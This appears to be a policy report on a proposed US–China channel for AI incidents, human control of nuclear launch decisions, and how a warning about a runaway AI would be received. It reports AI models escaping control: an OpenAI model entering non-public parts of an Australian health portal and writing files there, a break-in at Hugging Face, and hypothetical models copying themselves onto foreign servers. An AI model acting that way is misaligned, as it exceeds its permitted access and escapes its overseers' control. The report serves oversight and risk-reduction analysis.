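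By 5 December 2026, 71 days after the end of Xi's visit to Washington, neither government had announced a working AI channel. This is only moderate evidence that there isn't one, because governments have good reasons not to publish the details of an emergency line, but they usually like to announce that one exists. The United States and the Soviet Union took 71 days to put their first hotline into service, from signing the agreement, which specified the cable route, on 20 June 1963 to opening the line on 30 August. An AI channel should have been easier to set up, since it didn't require installing teleprinters.

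Bessent's speech added one new subject. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, though the Chinese side had not announced this. The idea resembles Matt Sheehan's proposal for technical exchanges on problems that both countries share. It would be useful preparation for step 4, which is about the facts of a particular incident, because engineers who have compared test methods would understand each other's warnings better.

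### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of that year in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The official Chinese account doesn't show how it might have done so.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The only new document the two sides agreed to write is an action plan for the overall relationship. That plan could cover AI, and it would be real progress if it named the offices responsible for the incident channel.

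Xinhua's longer Chinese version, unlike the English one, reports that Trump named "super intelligence" (超级智能), along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. So Chinese state media will print the term when reporting Trump's remarks, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

Xi's wording had changed slightly since September. In Washington he had named misuse as the danger to prevent together. In Shenzhen he spoke of safety risks and repeated the old formula about AI always staying under human control. But he doesn't use 失控 (loss of control) in either readout, though he had used it in his Shanghai speech in July. Readouts are summaries, so these differences are weak evidence of what he said, but Xi isn't on record as having raised loss of control by that name with the American president.

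Some reports went further, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which says the two leaders agreed on basic safety measures. Its source is an interview with the American broadcaster NBC, in which Trump said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump's exact words are uncertain because BigGo Finance may have translated them back from Japanese, as its conversion of sums into yen suggests.

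Even if the quotations are accurate, Trump was describing a shared opinion, not an agreement that either side could hold the other to. Nobody has published a text, a list of measures or a date, and Xinhua's accounts don't mention guardrails. Trump's remarks still have some significance, because he had been dismissive of guardrails two months earlier.

There is also no public record of a separate session of the US–China AI dialogue in November, so nobody outside the two governments can say who attended or what they agreed, if it took place at all. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, only that the next dialogue was due that month. Several things could explain this:

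- **The meeting slipped.** Officials had a summit, a tariff deal and a new trade council to deal with in the same fortnight.
- **It happened quietly.** Negotiators could have discussed AI inside a trade meeting, as they did in September. But China's commerce ministry announced the September talks within days.
- **The two governments count Shenzhen itself.** Bessent's remark that the summit would advance the dialogue fits this best. He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were in the room with Xi. But a conversation between presidents about trade, Taiwan and AI could hardly have gone into how to test a model.

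Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, where the American, Chinese and Russian presidents held their first three-way meeting on the same day, with Xi presiding, according to Caixin. Nobody has announced an offer to include Russia in the incident channel, although the meeting was an obvious occasion to make one.

### Trump's reluctance

Trump agreed to the channel in September but said then that he didn't want to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the summit as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. BigGo Finance reports that on the day Trump told NBC he favoured minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed, and wouldn't allow, strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI.

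Trump's reluctance is less of an obstacle to the incident channel than it sounds. A channel for warnings doesn't slow down any American company, which is probably why he accepted it so easily. His reluctance matters more for what comes before an incident. Abiri argues that an alert system only becomes useful after something has gone wrong, so the talks should next cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy, presumably the preference for light regulation, stands in the way.

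He has a point, but the order he suggests may be hard to follow. The two governments have little chance of agreeing on duties for developers while neither has detailed ones at home. They could more easily agree to report any AI system that escapes a test environment and reaches the other's networks, and they might then learn from the reports which duties they need.

### Chip controls and accusations of copying

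On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. Asked the same day about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the leaders met. Five days later, Caixin reported that Washington had added several more Southeast Asian companies, including one linked to Alibaba, to its export blacklist.

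China didn't cancel the summit over the November chip limits. That counts against the ulterior-motive view, which predicted walkouts of this kind. But it isn't strong evidence that Beijing puts AI safety first, because Xi also wanted lower tariffs and American restraint over Taiwan, and he would have lost the chance to press for both if he had cancelled.

Chip controls would make it harder for the two governments to cooperate in an emergency, which is a more serious problem than the usual worry that they take up time in meetings. Suppose a runaway AI is operating in a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, on chips the company wasn't supposed to have. To help American engineers stop it, Chinese officials would have to tell them where the machines are and what hardware they use. An American export control officer could use the same facts to blacklist the company. The company would therefore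 have a strong reason to hide the machines from its own government as well as from the US.

The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that neither will use information from the incident channel to enforce export controls. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally don't fine pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes. Such an agreement would be politically difficult in Washington, where critics would call it an amnesty for smugglers. But without a promise of this kind, it is hard to see why a Chinese official would give a location.

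American accusations that Chinese companies copy US models raise a similar difficulty. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. An official who believes these accusations will be slow to give Chinese companies details of how an American model behaves, even if those details would help to contain the model.

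An escape could also look like theft. If an American model copied itself onto a Chinese company's server, the company would have a stolen frontier model without having done anything wrong. Washington would want every copy deleted and might not believe that this had happened. Beijing might be tempted to let its engineers study the model first. Unlike in an attack on Chinese banks, the two governments' interests could diverge within hours of the warning.

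### AI as part of the trade talks

Putting AI under the trade talks has worked fairly well so far. Bessent has direct access to Trump, and He Lifeng is a vice premier, so both can get decisions faster than the mid-level officials who met in Geneva. They also meet often. Neither side wants to walk out of talks about tariffs on tens of billions of dollars of goods, which helps keep the AI discussions going. Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 partly because it lost little by doing so.

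The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and a warning about a dangerous AI shouldn't depend on getting something in return. Second, if the AI dialogue is on the same agenda as chip controls, Chinese negotiators will naturally ask for looser controls in return for cooperation on AI.

The other weakness is that trade officials are mostly poorly placed to handle an emergency. The Treasury isn't the main American agency for testing AI models or responding to cyberattacks, and China's commerce ministry doesn't supervise Chinese chatbots. A warning from Bessent's office would have to pass through at least two more agencies before it reached anyone who could isolate a server. The Chinese delegation in Geneva may have been better suited to an emergency, despite its many diplomats, because it included the CAC.

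The trade truce that protects the AI talks expires in January 2027. Both leaders have agreed to maintain it, according to BigGo Finance, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente. If the truce collapses before the incident channel has its own staff, the channel could end as the Geneva talks did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in December. The simplest way to protect the channel would be for each side to name a permanent office for it there, preferably one that doesn't negotiate tariffs.

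## Human control of nuclear launch decisions: how far the three powers agree

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is not known to have made a matching statement about AI, though its nuclear doctrine gives the decision to its president. The US-China agreement covers only the last step before a launch, so AI could still influence every earlier step.

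### The Lima statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks on AI. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI.

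Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. Chinese state television's account of the agreement in October 2026 used the words 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 ("human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons should be maintained"), which closely match the English. Its version of the passage on military AI omits the American call to consider the potential risks carefully, but the broadcaster may simply have shortened the text.

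Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before and that it would appear in the readout (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). The leaders signed nothing, set no review date and took on no obligation under international law, so either government could abandon the position without withdrawing from a formal agreement. Sullivan called it an important first step, according to WUTC (2024), an American public radio station.

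In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western promise. China agreed to a version of it in November 2024, more than two years after the Western powers made it.

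China's version is narrower, because it drops the word "informing". It leaves out several things that matter:

- **Early warning.** An AI system could still decide whether a flash on a satellite image is a missile.
- **Advice.** An AI system could still recommend targets, or recommend firing.
- **Orders given in advance.** A leader could approve a launch that will happen if certain conditions are met later. It is unclear whether a human has then controlled the decision.
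- **Verification.** Neither side can check. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret computers in the other country, and its engineers could change the software the day after the inspector left.

### How a machine can shape a human decision

Nuclear command, control and communications is the system of sensors, computers, people and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. In a typical sequence, an infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, computers compare the signal with those from known launches, and ground radars look for the missile. Officers judge whether the attack is real and brief the leader on the options. If the leader orders a strike, crews authenticate the order and fire.

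AI could help at any of these stages by sorting sensor data, combining intelligence reports, drawing up options or routing messages around damaged links. It could also steer the weapon, as in Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances without a crew.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and detection and assessment use up part of that. A president might then have perhaps ten minutes to decide. That isn't long enough to examine raw satellite data, so the president has to rely on reports from the system and the officers.

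A simple calculation shows how misleading such a report can be. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. Suppose also that at any given check the chance of a real attack is one in a million. (All these numbers are invented.) When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999), or about 0.1%.

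So the alarm is almost certainly false, even though the system is "99% accurate" in one sense. If a second system with the same error rates, such as a radar, independently reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 50%. This is why the American military looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. But if a single AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, it may make the same mistake twice, and the leader would see two confirmations that provide little more evidence than one.

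The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system that did not use AI reported five American missiles, apparently after misidentifying sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because the system was new and he didn't fully trust it. An officer might find it harder to disagree with an AI system that had been right for ten years.

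A recent American case was less dangerous but did involve AI. CNN reported in September 2026 that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Chinese state television, which has an interest in American mishaps, retold the story. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer reread the report and discovered that an analyst had written it with a chatbot. Human review caught the error only because the officer had time to check the report again.

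China is becoming more dependent on early-warning systems. It has long said it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it used to plan to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a newer effort to build an early-warning counterstrike force, which could fire before incoming missiles landed. A human would still decide whether to launch, but would do so based on sensor reports of an attack rather than an actual explosion.

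### What Washington and Beijing have said since

The Trump administration has endorsed a position similar to the Lima statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

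Bessent's statement is broader than the Lima agreement because it applies to all major military operations, but its requirement is weaker. At Lima, the leaders wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" in decisions that the AI "makes", a standard that an officer could meet by approving whatever the AI recommends. He didn't mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would be a major military action.

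Beijing hasn't clearly confirmed Bessent's account. Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen meeting contains the general formula about AI remaining under human control, but nothing about military use. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin missed a good opportunity that day to put human control in writing. In their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but didn't mention AI. They set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from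 unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue would still be the natural place for Russia to join the Lima statement.

China's own statements on military AI have become more frequent. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned of loss of control, partly in response to reports that the Pentagon wanted American companies to let it use their AI without restrictions. He said the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could become real, and that humans must lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI.

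The English version of his answer adds a promise that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", which is not in the ministry's Chinese text. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) put this promise in its first sentence, so foreign readers got a firmer commitment than Chinese ones. A translator probably did not invent the clause, because China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that such systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Neither official explained which weapon systems are "relevant".

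In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, China described the weapons it might be willing to ban. They would kill, act without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Two of these features, being impossible to stop and learning unpredictably, come close to loss of control. But the ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five features, which no army is likely to want, so China could support it without giving up anything it plans to build.

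### Russia's doctrine and the Perimeter system

Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima statement. It reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, as the 2020 version did. This officially commits Russia to a human decision, but the doctrine doesn't address AI. It also allows nuclear use when Russia receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way, which makes the president's decision depend on the warning system.

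On military AI more generally, Russia accepts the principle of human control, but it has argued in its papers for the UN expert group that each state should choose its own forms of control, and that direct control by a person need not be the only one. It has suggested that either a human operator or a "higher-level control system", which could itself be a machine, should be able to step in and switch a weapon off.

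Any Russian promise would also have to be compatible with Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. The most careful public account is in the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system. It entered service in 1985, and worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. This gave permission in advance.
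2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground.
3. The system checked whether the General Staff could still communicate.
4. If there had been explosions and the General Staff was silent, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If these officers chose to act, they launched special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

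Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. The system is therefore semi-automatic, and popular accounts of a doomsday machine that fires by itself are probably wrong. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Outsiders don't know how Russia has modernised it since, or whether it now uses AI.

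Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would arguably satisfy the Lima statement, because a leader switches it on and an officer launches the rockets. But the officers in the bunker would know almost nothing about the outside world except what they learned from the sensors, so their decision would be a weak safeguard against a sensor fault.

Yarynich thought the system made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was real. This is plausible, provided that the leader still believes under pressure that retaliation is certain.

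Russia may also gain from keeping other countries unsure whether humans fully control its nuclear launches. During a quarrel with Trump in July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand", and Trump responded by announcing that he was moving two submarines. A clear pledge of human control would make such threats less frightening.

This may be part of why Moscow has not publicly made the matching pledge that the United States, Britain and France have asked for, though the war in Ukraine probably matters more. Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in February 2023, and a year later foreign minister Sergei Lavrov turned down an American offer of nuclear talks, arguing that they couldn't be separated from Western support for Ukraine. Russia's refusal to negotiate with these three governments isn't evidence that it wants machines to launch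 its missiles.

### Votes at the United Nations

In autumn 2025 the UN General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command for the first time, in a resolution led by Mexico. The resolution mainly called for humans to maintain control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. This is much broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the systems that inform a launch decision.

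The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and the United States were among the nine against, along with Britain, France, North Korea and Israel, but China was not. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

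| Text | What humans must control | Includes the machines that advise? | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Yes, where critical | United States, Britain, France |
| Lima statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | United States, China |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | 118 states in committee, none with nuclear weapons |
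| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Major military actions (humans "involved") | No | United States and China, according to Bessent |

The United States, Britain and France had all promised human control three years before they voted against the resolution, so they can't have opposed it because they wanted to automate nuclear launches. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also reaffirms that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement that nuclear-armed states rarely vote for.

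Washington also objected more broadly to the UN making rules for AI. It voted against a second 2025 resolution, on military AI in general, arguing that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. In December 2024, however, the United States had supported an earlier resolution on military AI, which the Assembly passed by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

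America's position on autonomous weapons changed in the same way. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, China abstained and Russia voted against. In the committee vote of November 2025, 156 states were in favour and 5 were against, including Russia and the United States. Russia has consistently argued that a second process would undermine the expert group in Geneva, which decides by consensus and so gives Russia a veto.

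Most other governments still support such resolutions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives one count. But the General Assembly can't bind its members, and a rule on nuclear command would have little effect unless the states with nuclear weapons accepted it.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits in 2023, on the responsible use of AI in the military domain (REAIM). These have followed a similar course:

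- **The Hague, February 2023.** The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia.
- **Seoul, September 2024.** About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but didn't endorse it, two months before the Lima statement. Russia was again absent.
- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026.** Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

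The United States also has a declaration on military AI, which neither China nor Russia has joined. The first version, from February 2023, included the Western wording on human control of actions that inform nuclear decisions. American officials removed it from the version they opened for signature that November.

Simple indifference to human control does not easily explain why China rejected a document in Seoul and then accepted a stronger sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. In Lima it negotiated a single sentence as an equal, while in Seoul it may have been reluctant to endorse a text that Washington's allies had drafted. If that was the reason, Beijing might be more willing to settle the details of AI emergencies directly with Washington than at a summit.

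### From nuclear weapons to runaway AI

The nuclear statement is evidence that the United States and China can agree on controlling AI while they are in a dispute over chips. China also made this promise without waiting for the UN.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions required little of either country. Neither had to remove a system, share information or trust the other's word, and if one government broke the promise, the other might never find out. No leader is known to want to hand over the power to start a nuclear war. China's Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army, so it is especially unlikely to delegate its most important decision to software.

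If the shared-danger view is right, such promises should become more detailed and more states should join them. Neither has happened so far. Bessent's wording in 2026 is vaguer than Biden's in 2024, and Russia still hasn't joined. This is slight evidence against the view, though the three-way nuclear dialogue could change this assessment if it produces anything.

Dealing with a runaway AI would require much more than a commitment to human control of nuclear launches. The Lima statement involves no warning, so it does not help estimate how likely Beijing would be to believe one, or what it would lose by acting on a false one. Beijing could keep its nuclear promise and still ignore an urgent American message about a runaway AI on a server in Guizhou.

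The part of the nuclear case that the leaders left out contains a closer parallel. Suppose a Chinese early-warning system mistakenly reports American missiles, and Chinese officials call Washington to ask about them. The Americans say they have launched nothing, but they would also say that if they were attacking. Chinese officials would have a few minutes to decide whether to believe the Americans or their own warning system.

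## Whether a warning about a runaway AI would be understood and answered

A warning about a runaway AI would probably get from Washington to Beijing even before the incident channel is working, because the two governments have embassies, military contacts and trade negotiators who know each other. It is much less certain that the officials who received it would know what it meant or what to do next. Older nuclear and cyber arrangements could carry a warning between Washington and Moscow, but nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

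### What the governments would have to settle first

Governments have faced this problem before, with nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union took two days to admit the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. By that autumn, states had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which settles most of the questions that the AI channel leaves open. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to it.

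| Question | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US–China incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts?** | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no public definition |
| **Who decides?** | The state where the accident happens | Not public |
| **How fast is notice due?** | "Forthwith" | Quickly, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with no public deadline |
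| **Which facts?** | Time, place, likely cause, and what has escaped | Not public |
| **What does the receiver do?** | Nothing, though a companion convention makes states answer a request for help promptly, even if they refuse | Not public |

Deciding what counts is harder for AI than for radiation, which instruments can measure at a border. Wang Zhiyuan, writing on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that logged 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control between February and 9 August 2026. July had 306 of them, or about ten a day. Most of the cases did no real harm. If the channel carried all of them, officials would soon stop reading the messages.

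Wang also relays American press reports that only a serious national security threat would qualify. The examples were sabotage by an AI, involvement with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, leaks of technology, and attacks on critical facilities. This threshold would exclude trivial faults, but an escaped model on a foreign server might not meet it until the model acted, when a warning could be too late. It might be better for each government to report any model of its own that was running on the other country's machines without permission, whatever the model had done so far.

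The September agreement doesn't settle who judges whether a threat is serious. Wang thinks this worries Beijing because, if one side writes the definition, the line becomes a way for one government to pressure the other. Letting each government judge for itself is simple, but it lets each keep quiet about anything embarrassing. Judging together would require them to meet first. The most practical arrangement is probably for each side to send notices on its own judgement, and for both to review afterwards which notices should have come sooner.

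Whoever received a warning would need to know whose model it was, whether anyone had ordered its actions, how to recognise it and how to stop it. American officials have been wary of anything that looks like technical help. Before the Geneva talks in 2024, one told reporters that talks with Beijing were not about "any form of technical collaboration", according to TechCentral. Telling a foreign government how to stop a rogue model isn't joint research, but an official who has to clear the message in an emergency may not want to take responsibility for making that distinction.

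Responders who have the facts may also lack the tools to use them. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after the July break-in because the models it tried first refused to help, as their providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. An emergency team could meet the same refusals, so it would need to arrange suitable tools in advance.

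### Beijing's questions and Washington's list

The most specific agenda from the Chinese side is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"). Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Its writers saw at least three realistic subjects for the talks:

- **Definitions.** The two sides would work out how to classify and grade AI risks. They would have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control (严重失控).
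- **Notification.** They would settle which incidents to report, how soon, and what information to share when a model gets out of control or escapes. They would also settle what should follow if one side failed to report.
- **A wider framework.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would be heard.

The account has no authority to speak for the government. Its writers quote an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations, but only as saying that time had been short and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. The writers may have chosen the three subjects themselves. Still, a state-linked outlet was asking the right questions in public and using 失控 (loss of control) to describe the behaviour of models, while Xi Jinping wasn't using the word in his reported conversations with Donald Trump.

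Washington's agenda comes mainly from Bessent. According to Sing Tao, he told CNBC in September that he wanted a common view of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors. EconoTimes reported that his November agenda included pre-release testing, human command, and quick notice of serious incidents.

The two lists overlap on the most useful subjects, runaway systems and notification. They differ on whether to involve other countries, since the Trump administration rejects anything that looks like global governance, and on what happens to a government that fails to report. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September agreement as a pair of confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The agreement has no means of enforcement or verification, so a penalty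 for failing to report would make it a different kind of agreement, and even the 1986 convention sets no such penalty.

A penalty would also be unfair unless governments knew what their companies' models were doing. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the usual precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are American and Russian offices set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange arms-control notices around the clock. They work because each government reports on its own missiles. Frontier AI belongs to private companies, American regulation is light, and some of the recent intrusions became known only because the companies reported them. China's reporting rules are triggered by damage, so they would also miss an escape that caused none. Neither government requires its developers to report every escape, so neither could honestly promise today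 to report them all.

Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could move first and build trust while Washington moved more slowly. California could compare reporting rules with Chinese regulators. But under the US Constitution, a state needs Congress's consent to make an agreement with a foreign power, and California has no authority over a response outside its borders.

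### LaRoche's warning about mistaken attacks

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article, he cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication.

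Hugging Face discovered the July break-in but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Stella Biderman, who runs the research group EleutherAI, thought people would have considered the break-in "an act of cyberwarfare" if a Chinese model had done it.

Beijing has its own reasons to be suspicious of the United States. In March 2026 it objected to reported American plans for AI-powered reconnaissance and possible cyberattacks against Chinese critical infrastructure, according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026). A Chinese official who remembered those reports and found an American AI model inside a power company's network would probably not think first of an accident.

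An American official would have similar doubts about a Chinese explanation. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in which the company's own model did 80 to 90% of the work. Because a deliberate attack can now look almost autonomous, a government behind one could plausibly claim that its model had escaped.

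The worst case would be an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that either capital might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Their proposals included putting nuclear systems off limits, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). Al-Sayed adds that the 2022 American nuclear policy suggests the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, possibly including cyberattacks.

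It is less clear that shared criteria would prevent the mistake, and the Cold War example partly counts against LaRoche here. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree in writing on which nuclear incidents they had to report until 1971. Neither side needed a definition on 8 June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

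But Johnson knew where his own aircraft were going. A president who heard that an American model had been found on a Chinese bank's computers would have to ask the company what the model was doing there, and the company might not know. Criteria therefore matter more for AI than they did for the hotline, because companies would use them to decide what to report to their government.

Criteria can't show that a caller is honest, though they might help indirectly. If two governments had exchanged 20 small notices that all turned out to be true, the 21st would be easier to believe. Yuyuan Tantian makes the related point that without notification, there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. A late notice would weaken trust, since it could look like a story made up after getting caught.

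### The Australian health statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures on public health spending. The model was researching health costs in an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

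OpenAI and the Australian government differ on what the model did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a "hack" and said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side had found evidence that it reached patients' records.

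The model was acting outside human direction, but nothing suggests that OpenAI couldn't have stopped it after noticing. The incident therefore meets only half of the definition of loss of control, but it would count under Li Qiang's broader wording, which requires only one of the two halves. Two governments using these different definitions would disagree about whether to report it.

Australia isn't part of the US–China channel, and as an American ally it had little reason to suspect an attack. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry instead, nobody could have warned Beijing in June, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion. The company found the problem in a review in August, according to Chinese state television. If it had told Washington at once, and Washington had called Beijing the same day, the warning would have arrived 10 to 40 days earlier than OpenAI's did, depending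 on when in August the company found the problem. It would still have come at least 44 days after the intrusion, and only better monitoring at the company could have shortened that delay.

Washington might well not have called. Aggregate health statistics are hardly a national security matter, so a threshold based on harm would not have required reporting the incident over the channel. Beijing would probably have thought it warranted a call, particularly if Chinese technicians had found an American system on a government server first. A threshold based on unauthorised entry into the other government's systems would have covered the incident.

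A government that receives a warning also has to pass it on internally. Albanese spoke publicly two weeks after OpenAI's notice, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra. The two-week wait did little harm in this case, but a model that was still spreading could have moved many times in that period.

### The Chinese ship

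American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's error, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times about CNN's September report. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and didn't specify what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which commands American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. According to Wang, China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter. The story is credible, but neither government has confirmed it.

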